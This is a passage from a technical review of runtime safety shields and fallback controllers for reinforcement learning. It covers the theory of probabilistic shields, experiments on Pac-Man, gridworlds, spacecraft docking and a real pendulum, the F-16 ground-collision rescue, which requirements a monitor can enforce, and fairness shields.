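Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can violate the property with high probability. They consider a shield that rates each action as if every later choice were the worst possible and applies an absolute limit to the rating, but this might leave the policy with no allowed action. They also calculate risk over a limited number of steps, ten in their experiments with the arcade game Pac-Man. With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the player from being encircled.

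### Why no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

A shield that records the route can handle the three-stage journey by allowing the second shortcut only to travellers who took the safe road first. But Heck and colleagues prove that memory is not always enough.

In their example, chance sends the system into a left or a right branch with equal probability. Each branch offers a harmless action and a tempting one that is certain to end in disaster. The probability of disaster must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the tempting action only on the left, or only on the right, has a risk of exactly 0.5, so it is acceptable. A policy that takes it on both branches is certain to end in disaster.

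Any safe shield interferes with some acceptable policy. Suppose the system is in the left branch and the policy proposes the tempting action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the acceptable policy that takes that action only on the left. If the shield allows the action, it has to block the tempting action on the right to stay within the limit, and so interferes with the acceptable policy that takes that action only on the right.

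Recording the whole run doesn't help, because the shield's decision depends on what the policy *would have done* in the other branch. Analysing the policy could reveal this, but the reason for using a shield is to avoid that analysis.

The theorem covers every limit strictly between 0 and 1. For a limit of 0.1, one can add an earlier random step that leads to the two branches 20% of the time and otherwise ends the run safely. With a limit of 0, the conflict disappears because allowing any risk in either branch already exceeds the limit. Heck and colleagues confirm that the classical shield then has both properties.

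The result matters for quick moral judgements because requiring them never to go wrong would probably rule out most of them. A more realistic requirement would limit how often they do serious harm. The theorem doesn't prevent a monitor from enforcing such a limit. But a monitor that examines only the cases that come up will sometimes have to block a policy that takes a risk in the current case, even if it is careful in all others.

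### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

An *optimistic* shield calculates risk as if the policy would have behaved as safely as possible in every branch it did not enter. It adds up the extra risk the policy has taken along the actual path, weighting each amount by the probability of getting that far. In the three-stage journey, the safest policy has a risk of 0.1 and the limit is 0.2, so the policy can add at most 0.1. The first shortcut adds 0.19 − 0.10 = 0.09, which the shield allows. The second would add another 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks it because the total would be 0.171.

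In the two-branch example, the limit on the probability of disaster is 0.5. Taking the tempting action in either branch adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to that probability, so the optimistic shield allows it in both, and disaster is certain if the policy takes it both times. Heck and colleagues prove that an optimistic shield never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the probability of disaster stays within the limit.

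A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about the other branches and about later choices, and allows a risky action only if the worst case stays within the limit. The worst policy for the three-stage journey has a risk of 0.271, so the traveller must first reduce the worst case by 0.071. Taking the safe road at the first stage reduces it by 0.081, after which the shield allows the second shortcut, but it never allows the first. In the two-branch example, it blocks both tempting actions. A pessimistic shield guarantees that risk stays within the limit, but it rejects many acceptable policies.

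A *saturated* shield guarantees the safety limit, and allowing any further policy would break that guarantee. A problem usually has many saturated shields. With the two branches, one allows the tempting action only on the left and another allows it only on the right. Others divide the risk, allowing the action with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right, for a total risk of at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. The safety limit doesn't determine which shield to use, so the designer must choose where the policy may take risks.

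Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist, but they have no general algorithm for computing one. They build safe shields that get closer to saturation as they process more data. An *offline* shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. A program then goes through a log of situations and choices, and adds each choice if even the worst policy the enlarged shield would allow stays within the limit. The order of the log matters, because once the shield allows the tempting action on the left, adding the one on the right would let the worst policy exceed the limit.

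An *online* shield needs no log. It blocks a new risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode onwards. The delay is necessary because a shield that updated immediately would allow the risky action in whichever branch the system had just entered, and the policy could take that action every time.

### How much the shields allow in practice

Heck and colleagues compared the shields in four simulated settings: a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, a battery-powered device that has to serve requests, and two drone-delivery tasks. In each setting they tested a greedy policy that ignored safety, one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random. They tested each policy with three limits, for a total of 36 combinations.

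The original δ-shield was no more permissive than the classical one. In all four settings some policy avoids disaster completely, so the safest action has a risk of 0, and δ times any positive risk is greater than 0. The more useful comparison is with an additive δ-shield, which uses the difference between an action's risk and the safest action's risk instead of their ratio. The table gives some results for the greedy policy. Each cell under a shield contains the probability of disaster, then the share of the policy's choices that the shield allowed.

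| Setting and limit | Disaster without a shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10.0%, 20% | 10.0%, 20% |
| Corridor, 20% | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 94% | 12.5%, 97% |
| Battery device, 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 4.7%, 84% | 5.0%, 85% |
| Smaller drone task, 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |
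| Larger drone task, 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 20.0%, 74% |

The additive δ-shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations, while the online and offline shields never did. In the larger drone task it was both safe and more permissive than either, but nothing guaranteed that in advance. The second row also shows that the safe shields restricted the policy more than necessary. The greedy policy's risk in the corridor was already below 20%, so a maximally permissive shield would have allowed all of its choices.

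The optimistic and pessimistic shields did poorly. With the random policy in the corridor and a limit of 5%, the optimistic shield allowed everything, and the probability of disaster was 73%. The pessimistic shield allowed about as little as the classical one.

Offline shields allowed the random policy no more choices than the classical shield did in the smaller drone task, probably because a random policy rarely repeats the same history. Ignoring history and using only the present state raised the share of allowed choices there from 72% to 81%, at a limit of 20%. In the corridor with the greedy policy and a limit of 10%, the same change reduced the share from 20% to 2%.

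The online shield handled 700 to 1,800 decisions a second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical shield. None of the shields needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. Most of the offline shields came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 recorded steps. The test problems were small, with at most 87,000 states, and the researchers knew all the probabilities.

### When the probabilities come from data

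Engineers usually have to estimate these probabilities. Suppose a robot has tried an action 100 times without falling into the pit. The simplest estimate of the risk is zero, but the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval, runs from zero to 3.6%. After 1,000 trials without a fall, its upper end is 0.37%. If the limit were 1%, a shield that relies on the simple estimate would allow the action in both cases, even though the interval after 100 trials includes risks above the limit.

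In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) compute a *robust* shield, which keeps to the limit under the worst probabilities inside such intervals. If the intervals contain the true values with 95% confidence, the guarantee holds in the real environment with the same confidence. Data alone can't show that an event is impossible, so the method also requires either a list of the possible transitions or a known minimum probability for each.

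The experiments covered three simulated environments, with two variants of each and between 10 and 20,000 samples for every pair of state and action. Shields built on simple estimates often broke the limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields stayed within it but earned less reward when data were scarce, and sometimes could not be built from very few samples. Each safety measurement came from only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the main evidence for the robust shields is the proof.

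Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, under some conditions, their shield allows every safe policy. Before each random step, the policy must choose an action and also divide its remaining *violation budget*, the probability of disaster it may still use, among the possible next states. Because of this extra requirement, the result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem.

In the two-branch example the budget is 0.5. A policy that gives in only on the left assigns a budget of 1 to the left branch and 0 to the right, for an average of 0.5. A policy that gives in only on the right does the reverse. A policy that gives in on both would need an average of 1, so the shield blocks it. The shield can allow either of the first two policies because each assigns its budgets before chance picks the branch. The theorem doesn't cover this shield, because it applies to shields that receive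 only the history and the proposed action, and this one also receives the budgets. The disadvantage is that developers have to build the policy to allocate budgets, so they can't simply add the shield to a finished policy.

### Shields that change during use

The robust method collects its data from a simulator before training. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) collects data while the policy is learning behind the shield, and recomputes the shield as the estimates improve. It assumes that the possible transitions are known, but not their probabilities.

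A cautious shield can block actions that the policy would need to try in order to measure their risk. Suppose the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A shield that uses the upper figure blocks the action, so the policy may never gather the data that would show it to be acceptable. A shield that uses the lower figure allows the action and gathers the data, but the real risk may be 30%. Brorholt and colleagues call this second shield optimistic too, but the favourable assumption here is about the environment, not about the policy's behaviour in other branches. Their shields look a fixed number of steps ahead and do not count risks already taken, so local risks can still add up to more than the limit.

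If the required strictness changes but the model does not, a δ-shield can apply a new δ immediately because it stores the risk of every action in a table. Jansen and colleagues use this to relax the shield when the policy stops making progress and tighten it again once progress resumes. This trades safety for performance while the policy is stuck.

A new rule about what counts as a violation requires a new winning region, and the system may already be outside it. Suppose the robot in the four-state world is in B when a new rule forbids going back. Its only remaining action leads to C, where every action may lead to the pit. A computer can calculate a new shield, whose winning region is A alone, but no shield can guarantee the robot's safety from B. Designers can prevent this only if they anticipate the change. If the original model had included the possible new rule as one of the environment's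 moves, the calculation would have removed B from the winning region at the start, and the shield would have kept the robot in A.

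## How have shields and fallbacks performed in experiments and on real machines?

The proofs for shields and fallbacks cover only the case where the monitor is running and its model is right. They don't establish whether a policy can learn its task behind a monitor, whether it would still be safe without one, or whether the arrangement works on a machine with friction and delays. Most experiments on learning use small simulations. Evidence from real machines is scarcer, and one of the best-documented rescues by a fallback involved a human pilot, not a learned policy.

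### Learning behind a shield

Jansen and colleagues tested their δ-shield on Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. The player earns 10 points per dot and loses 1 per step. The game ends when the player clears the maze, which earns 500 points, or gets caught, which loses 500. A simple policy learned to play over 300 games, with or without a shield that looked ten steps ahead. The results come from those games, so they describe performance during learning.

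| Maze | Ghosts | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Average score without | Average score with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

The shield doesn't rule out capture, and a single ghost still caught the player in about 16% of games. With four ghosts, the policy essentially never won, but the shield kept the player alive longer and raised its score by about 470 points. To average 340 in games that end in capture, the player must have collected at least 84 dots per game, compared with at least 37 without the shield.

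In another test, a forklift had to collect packages and take them to an exit without hitting other forklifts. The researchers shielded only the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. The forklift succeeded in 16% of runs with no shielded crossings, 31% with two and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight made little difference, so a shield may not need to cover every state if the dangerous ones are close together.

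In other early experiments, shields had mixed effects on performance. A simulated car learned to drive around a block faster with a shield and never hit a wall, while an unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, a shield prevented every violation but didn't change how well the policy played.

These shields could see the state of the game. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) studied six grid-based tasks in which the policy sees only part of the world, such as avoiding a moving robot that is often out of sight. A state estimator lists every state that fits the observations so far, and the shield allows an action only if it is safe in all of those states. Like a classical shield, this one needs no probabilities.

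Carr and colleagues also tested removing the shield, either suddenly after 1,000 training episodes or gradually, by applying it with a probability that fell from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six tasks, with at most one violation per episode.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
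| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

A policy that trains only behind a shield never receives the penalty for a forbidden action. If the shield is then removed suddenly, the policy has to learn about those actions by taking them. Gradual removal exposes it to a few penalties while the shield still blocks most mistakes. Gradual removal worked much better, but five violations remained, and no proof covers the policy once the shield is off.

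The shield also helped the policies learn their tasks. In one task, a policy that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield it couldn't crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps, so the learning algorithm had many more examples of success to learn from. In another task, an unshielded policy settled in a corner where the moving robot could not reach it, and earned an average reward of −100 when 991 was possible.

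The benefit was small when the shield had little to block. In the Evade task, the shield blocked moves with a very low chance of collision, so an unshielded policy rarely collided when it made them. The goal was also hard to find, and a shield blocks dangerous moves without guiding the policy towards the goal. Random moves reached the goal about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one.

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present a software library that adds shields to standard training programs and test it in two gridworlds. In the first, the policy has to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping north or south depending on how a tile tilts. They compare shields that limit each action's risk to 1% or 0.1% with no shield, averaging five runs of each.

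With either shield, the policy earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava a small number of times. Some falls are expected because these shields allow a little risk at every step. The unshielded policy also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept falling in throughout training. Someone looking only at the reward could have concluded that it had learned the task well.

The other gridworld contains an adversary that follows a fixed patrol route. The shield allowed no risk and assumed the adversary might do anything. The shielded policy still learned quickly to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the adversary reliably.

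These conditions favour a shield. Pranger and Könighofer's software generates the model from the gridworld, so the two match by construction. For other environments, someone has to write the model and a function that translates the policy's observations into the model's states. If that function is wrong, the shield checks the wrong state. The software also lists every state individually, which limits it to small problems.

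### Do policies come to depend on the fallback?

Suppose a spacecraft's policy commands full thrust close to another spacecraft, and the fallback brakes instead. The docking succeeds, and the learning algorithm rewards the policy for commanding full thrust. A policy trained this way may do well as long as the fallback is there to correct it.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested this by training 880 policies. They used three simulated tasks, two standard learning algorithms (PPO and SAC), and four kinds of runtime assurance. They repeated each combination with ten random seeds, which set the random choices made during training. They then ran every finished policy 100 times with runtime assurance and 100 times without it.

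They were so thorough because they had tried to replicate earlier studies of safe learning and found that, in some, the safe methods had easier starting positions or more careful tuning. Once they corrected for this, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared. They don't name the shielding experiments above, but their criticism is a reason to be careful with results from a few runs, especially claims that shields speed up learning.

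In the docking task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target. It must come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. Its speed limit depends on the distance d, in metres:

speed limit = 0.2 + 0.00205d.

This gives about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres. The next table shows results for two-dimensional docking, using PPO and a Simplex switch with an explicit safe set. The last column counts the time steps per run in which the policy broke a speed limit when run without correction.

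| How the policy trained | Success with the fallback | Success without it | Violations per run without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fallback, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| No fallback, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Fallback, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Fallback, penalty for each intervention | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Fallback, trained on the corrected actions | 0% | 0% | 18 |

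The policy in the third row docked about as often without the fallback as with it, but it had not learned to operate safely on its own. Its unsupervised runs lasted about 230 steps, and it broke a speed limit in 155 of those steps. A small penalty for each intervention reduced the violations to about one per run and slightly improved the success rate.

The result in the last row matches the pendulum experiment by Phan and colleagues, where training on the fallback's corrections also failed. The docking policies broke a limit at nearly every step, and their runs without the fallback ended after about 18 steps.

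Hamilton and colleagues found that policies sometimes came to depend on the fallback. The result varied with the random seed and with how the monitor computed the safe set. When the monitor simulated the fallback's path instead of using a precomputed set, policies trained without a penalty docked successfully in 92% of runs with the fallback and 34% without it. For policies trained with the penalty, the figures were 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, however, the penalised policies succeeded about 90% of the time with or without the fallback.

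We can learn little about SAC from the docking experiments, because no SAC policy in this version of the task docked in more than 6% of runs. The reward values came from an environment tuned for PPO. Across all the experiments, penalising violations or interventions helped more consistently than preventing unsafe actions during training.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) tries to train policies that no longer need their safety filter, a monitor that corrects unsafe actions. In its hardest setting, three simulated agents move among four obstacles. With the filter removed, the agents collided in 98.3% of episodes after ordinary training with one algorithm, and in 8.0% with an algorithm that stays closer to the actions in its training data.

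An extra training step that taught the policies to imitate the filtered behaviour eliminated collisions in this setting. The researchers then tested the same policies with 16 agents, which was more crowded than anything in the training data. Every episode ended in a collision without the extra step, compared with 2% to 13% of episodes with it. Imitating a filter can therefore make a policy much safer, but the result is another learned policy, and nobody has verified how it behaves in new situations.

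### Training the policy and the filter as a pair

Dependence matters much less if the filter always stays in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) claims to prove that a policy trained entirely behind a safety filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. The policy needs no information about the filter, as long as the filter's corrections are part of its training environment.

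The theorem covers performance after unlimited training, not how quickly a policy learns. It also applies to the policy and filter together, so it is consistent with the failures Hamilton and colleagues observed after removing the fallback. An overcautious filter can still reduce performance.

Experiments support training a policy together with its filter or fallback. *FAITH* (2026), a method that learns both the policy and the filter, earned less reward when the policy did not train through the filter, because the policy never adapted to the corrections, and safety fell slightly. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), policies chose both a control command and how long to wait before the next one. Removing the fallback and its penalty shortened the average wait from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a cart-and-pole task, and control became less accurate. The researchers removed both at once, so the comparison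 doesn't separate their effects.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies the idea to competitive games between robots. An opponent may be able to exploit a robot by triggering its safety filter so that it replaces useful moves. The method therefore uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that interventions put the policy at a disadvantage during training and it learns strategies that avoid unnecessary ones.

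### A neural network on a real pendulum

Federico Nesti and colleagues built two physical Simplex systems for *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. One was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm with a rod swinging freely from its end. The controller has to keep the rod upright by moving the arm. The primary controller was a small neural network with 769 parameters, trained entirely in simulation. The fallback was a linear controller.

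The network ran on the same chip as the monitor and the fallback, but in a separate virtual machine. It ran under Linux and had no direct access to the sensors or the motor. The other virtual machine controlled the hardware and passed measurements to the network. If the Linux side crashed or was attacked, the fallback would therefore still have everything it needed to take over.

Every two milliseconds, the monitor combined the two angles and their rates of change into an instability index. The designers had calculated that the fallback could recover from any state with an index below 1. The monitor switched to the fallback when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only when the index fell below 0.1. It also checked that the network was still sending new commands, so it could respond to a stopped program as well as a bad command.

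In one recorded test, somebody pushed the pendulum and the monitor switched to the fallback, which recovered it. This shows that the components worked together on real hardware. Such a demonstration doesn't give a failure rate, and the push tested how the system responds to a disturbance more than how it responds to a bad network.

The design also departs from the theory. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires the monitor to predict the next state, but their monitor checked only the current one, so it could switch too late. They left out the prediction because computing time was short and because the calculated region was much smaller than the true one, which provided a safety buffer of unknown size.

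They never saw the missing prediction cause a failure. They also simulated recoveries from many points on the edge of the region, varying the model's physical parameters by 5%, and none failed. As they point out, sampling can't give an absolute guarantee, so these checks don't restore the proof, but the checks are good evidence for this pendulum under similar conditions.

The network also had to return each command within four milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured responses took 3.976. At one response every four milliseconds, 10,000 responses cover only 40 seconds of operation, so slower ones may well occur in longer use. A late command should reduce performance more than safety here, because the monitor can detect it and use the fallback.

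The second machine was a small rover that used a camera and a laser scanner to drive along a corridor while avoiding the walls and a few obstacles. It is hard to write equations that cover every unsafe situation in a corridor, so the monitor used a *safety envelope*, a set of limits such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. Nesti and colleagues report that the architecture handled unsafe behaviour by the learned components effectively on both machines. However, the argument for the rover's safety depends on whether somebody chose the right limits, whereas the pendulum's region came from an analysis of what its fallback could do.

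### The F-16 that recovered itself

The F-16's ground-collision system, Auto GCAS, has protected pilots since autumn 2014. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it rescued a student pilot over the Arizona desert in May 2016. He lost consciousness while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity and more than 400 knots. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds.

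The student's instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him to recover as he passed 12,500 feet, and again at 11,000 and 9,000 feet. The student's aircraft also gave the spoken warning "altitude, altitude" and later "pull up", but he was unconscious and could not respond. At about the time of the instructor's third call, Auto GCAS took control, rolled the wings level and then pulled up. It levelled the wings first because pulling up in a steeply banked aircraft mostly turns it sideways. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

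The aircraft had been losing more than 900 feet a second on average, and at that rate it would have lost another 3,000 feet in less than three and a half seconds. The warnings and the override probably relied on similar information, but a warning works only if the primary controller can respond. Auto GCAS also didn't have to detect that the pilot was unconscious. It predicted a collision and acted, as it would have if he had been distracted or had misjudged his height. This is the main reason to expect the approach to work for learned policies, which can fail for reasons that nobody understands at the time.

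A ground-collision system is meant for rare emergencies, but a badly trained policy can need correction almost constantly. In the docking experiment, policies that trained with a fallback but without a penalty triggered it in 242 of about 349 steps per run. The fallback was therefore in control for most of the run, and the task depended on a controller designed only to keep the system safe.

A single rescue also doesn't show how often the system intervenes when it shouldn't. Fighter pilots sometimes fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose. In a dive like the student's, a system that activated one second earlier would take control about 900 feet higher, but it would also take control from a conscious pilot who was about to pull up. Activating later reduces these false alarms but leaves less room for errors in the measured altitude or the terrain map. Hobbs and colleagues put safety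 first among the aims of runtime assurance, followed by staying as close as possible to what the primary controller requested.

False alarms are also harder to count in flight than in simulation. Hamilton and colleagues could run the same policy with and without its fallback and compare the results. When an aircraft takes control from a conscious pilot and pulls up, nobody can observe whether the pilot would have pulled up a moment later, so investigators have to infer it from the flight data and the pilot's account.

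## Which kinds of requirement can a runtime monitor enforce?

A monitor can keep a car from hitting a wall because a collision happens at a definite moment and the monitor can act before it. Many moral requirements are different. There is no definite moment at which a person has failed to help *eventually*, and a single hiring decision may not reveal whether an employer treats men and women alike. Computer scientists have studied which requirements a monitor can enforce, mainly to protect computers from untrusted programs. Their results apply to requirements that are already stated precisely, so the limits they found would apply to morality even if philosophers could formalise it perfectly.

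### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is the set of runs that satisfy it.

A property is a *safety* property if, for every run that violates it, there is a number i such that no continuation of the run's first i states satisfies it. In other words, nothing that happens later can repair the violation. For example, serving customers in order of arrival is a safety property, because once a shop has served someone ahead of an earlier customer, it can't undo that by serving everyone else correctly.

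A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens. Every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies the property. For example, "the shop eventually serves every customer" is a liveness property, because the shop may still serve a customer who has already waited for a year.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, someone who borrows a car should eventually return it and shouldn't wreck it before then. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part forbids any step that makes the requirement impossible to meet, and the liveness part requires the program to meet the requirement unless doing so has already become impossible.

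### Why a monitor that halts can enforce only safety

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it just before a violation. For example, a monitor could enforce the rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, halt the program when it tries to send a message.

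Schneider derives the limits of such a monitor from the fact that it must decide using only the finite part of one run that has happened so far. It can't compare the run with others, so whether a run satisfies the requirement must depend on that run alone. It can't allow a violation that later steps might correct, because the program may stop before then. It also has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, since otherwise it would never act. Any requirement that meets these conditions is a safety property.

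In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can block everything the seller might do except deliver the service, but it can't guarantee delivery, because the seller may do nothing. Similarly, a monitor could prevent damage to the borrowed car but couldn't ensure its return.

Monitors that halt a program are easy to combine, because a halted run satisfies all of their requirements. A monitor for a strict rule also enforces any looser rule that follows from it. So when no monitor can enforce the requirement designers want, they can sometimes enforce a stricter safety property instead, but the stricter property also forbids some harmless behaviour.

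### Holding actions back

Schneider's limit applies to monitors that must accept each action immediately or stop the program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker study a stronger kind, modeled as an *edit automaton*, which can suppress the program's actions and insert others. They require it to be sound, meaning that the resulting run always satisfies the property, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't change runs that already satisfy the property.

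Suppose a rule requires any program that acts to eventually record an audit. An edit automaton can enforce this by withholding every action while the program continues as if each had taken effect. When the program records the audit, the automaton releases all the actions in their original order. If the program never records one, none of its actions take effect, which satisfies the rule because a run with no actions needs no audit.

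A monitor that holds back actions until it can safely release them can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal* properties. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings do, so during an acceptable run the monitor keeps reaching points where it can release what it has held back. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties. The rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens is not. A program might always open the next file before closing the last one. It eventually closes every file, but once it has opened the first, at least one file is always open, so the monitor can never safely release the actions.

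The method also works only when the monitor can delay actions. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, let the program read the reply, and then decide whether to send it. Actions whose effect depends on their timing cause the same problem. A monitor could hold back a bank transfer or a document edit, but a robot can't proceed as if it had lifted a patient out of bed. For most physical actions, the monitor is left only with the power to insert actions, which a Simplex fallback already has.

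### Requirements on sets of runs

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) study requirements on the whole set of runs a system could produce. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, while a *hyperproperty* is a set of acceptable systems. "The average response time in every run is under one second" is an ordinary property, because each run passes or fails on its own. "The average over all runs is under one second" is a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if enough of the others are fast. A limit on the probability of disaster, such as 20%, is also a hyperproperty, because a single disaster doesn't show that the policy's risk was above the limit.

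Their main examples come from secrecy. Under *noninterference*, the commands of users with access to secrets must not affect what other users observe. Checking this requires comparing a run with one without those commands.

The requirement to treat similar people equally has the same form, with a person's group in place of the secret and the decision in place of the observation. Suppose a bank rejects a woman's loan application. Whether it treated her unequally depends on what it would have decided for a man with the same income and debts. If no such man applies, the run contains no decision to compare with hers.

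A monitor with access to the bank's policy could resubmit the applicant's form with the recorded sex changed. It would then use information about alternative runs, which Schneider's definition excludes. He leaves open how much more a monitor could enforce with such information. The test would also miss a policy that infers the applicant's sex from other entries on the form.

Adding a monitor for one requirement can break another that the policy satisfied, because a monitor works by removing runs. Removing runs can't violate a safety property, but it can violate a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but if only the runs that output the secret bit remain, the system reveals it. Similarly, a bank's policy might treat two groups equally until a monitor blocks loans to people with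 incomplete records, who are more common in one group.

### Sorting moral requirements

| Requirement | Kind | Can a monitor enforce it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never strike a person | Safety | Yes, if the fallback can stop in time |
| Help someone in need eventually | Liveness | Not without choosing a deadline |
| Help within ten minutes | Safety | Not by halting, but possibly with a fallback that can help |
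| Treat two groups alike | Hyperproperty | Only through a substitute, such as a running count |
| Do not act from malice | None of these, if runs contain only actions | No |

A monitor can enforce a rule against striking people the same way it keeps a car away from a wall, but it also needs a model of how people may move.

The duty to eventually help someone arises when that person needs help. A monitor can't prevent the need, and blocking the robot's other actions doesn't meet it. The monitor could make the robot help, but the requirement doesn't specify when. Intervening immediately would override a robot that was about to help anyway, while waiting would require a deadline.

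A ten-minute deadline turns the duty into a safety property, because the violation happens at a definite moment. Schneider discusses a similar rule for computers, under which nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can't enforce this rule by halting the program, because time keeps passing after the program stops. Stopping a robot likewise doesn't prevent it from missing its deadline.

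A fallback that can provide the help solves this problem. If the fallback needs four minutes to reach and help the person, it has to take control by minute six. But the robot must always stay close enough to reach anyone who might need help in time, and the guarantee fails if two people in opposite directions need help at once.

The deadline also changes the duty. At minute eleven the robot has already violated the safety property, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. The formal requirement therefore gives no reason to help late, even though the person may still need help. Designers could add a second deadline, but the same problem arises when that one passes.

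A rule against malice is even harder to enforce. Suppose two officials reject identical incomplete forms, one because the form is incomplete and the other out of spite. Their actions are the same, so a rule that considers only actions has to treat them the same way. Comparing runs might provide evidence of spite, for instance if the spiteful official approves incomplete forms from everyone else. Designers could also include the policy's internal state in the description of a run. "Never act while malicious" would then have the form of a safety property, but someone would still have to define which internal states are malicious.

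### Turning fairness into a count

In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) replace a requirement on many runs with one that a single run can violate. A classifier recommends accepting or rejecting people one at a time. For each person, their shield receives the person's group, the recommendation and the penalty for changing it, then makes the final decision. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that includes an extended version of the work, describes this as the first runtime method for protecting the fairness of decision-makers already in use.

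The designer chooses a number of people, T, and a limit, κ, on the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates:

|(accepted from A)/(applicants from A) − (accepted from B)/(applicants from B)| ≤ κ.

This is a version of *demographic parity*. It is a safety property because it must hold after T people in every run, not just on average, and anyone can check it by counting. Cano and colleagues also use *equal opportunity*, which compares acceptance rates only among people who turn out to merit acceptance, such as borrowers who would repay.

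The shield must stay within the limit while minimising the expected total penalty for changing recommendations. In the experiments every change carried the same penalty, so the shield minimised the expected number of changes.

A program computes the shield backwards from the last person. A final tally has a penalty of zero if it is within the limit and an infinite penalty otherwise. For each earlier tally, the program goes through every person who might come next, picks whichever has the lower penalty, following the recommendation or changing it, and averages the results using assumed probabilities. It needs only the tallies, not the order in which people arrived. For demographic parity and 100 people, this took about a second and 30 megabytes of memory. If the assumed probabilities are wrong, the shield may make unnecessary changes, but it still keeps to the limit.

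Suppose the limit is 10 percentage points and 99 of 100 people have applied. The shield has accepted 30 of 50 applicants from group A and 24 of 49 from group B. If the last applicant is from A, accepting them would raise the difference in acceptance rates to 11.8 points, so the shield must reject them. If the applicant is from B, rejecting them would raise the difference to 12 points, so the shield must accept them. In both cases, the applicant's group determines the decision, regardless of the recommendation or the applicant's qualifications.

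### What the shields cost

Cano and colleagues tested the method on four standard datasets: Adult (predicting income), COMPAS (reoffending), German Credit and Bank Marketing. The groups differed by race, gender or age. They trained classifiers with four methods designed to reduce bias and one ordinary method. They set limits from 5 to 20 points and simulated 30 runs for each combination, with 100 people per run for demographic parity and 75 for equal opportunity.

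Without a shield, the classifiers broke the limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, but with a shield they never broke it. The next table gives the range of accuracy loss across the five training methods for some of the datasets, at a limit of 10 points.

| Dataset and attribute | Loss under demographic parity | Loss under equal opportunity |
| --- | --- | --- |
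| Adult, gender | 0.4–1.9% | 8.2–11.7% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 6.5–8.7% | 1.6–3.3% |
| COMPAS, race | 0.6–1.5% | 17.6–20.3% |
| German Credit, gender | 0.3–1.4% | 52.3–54.4% |

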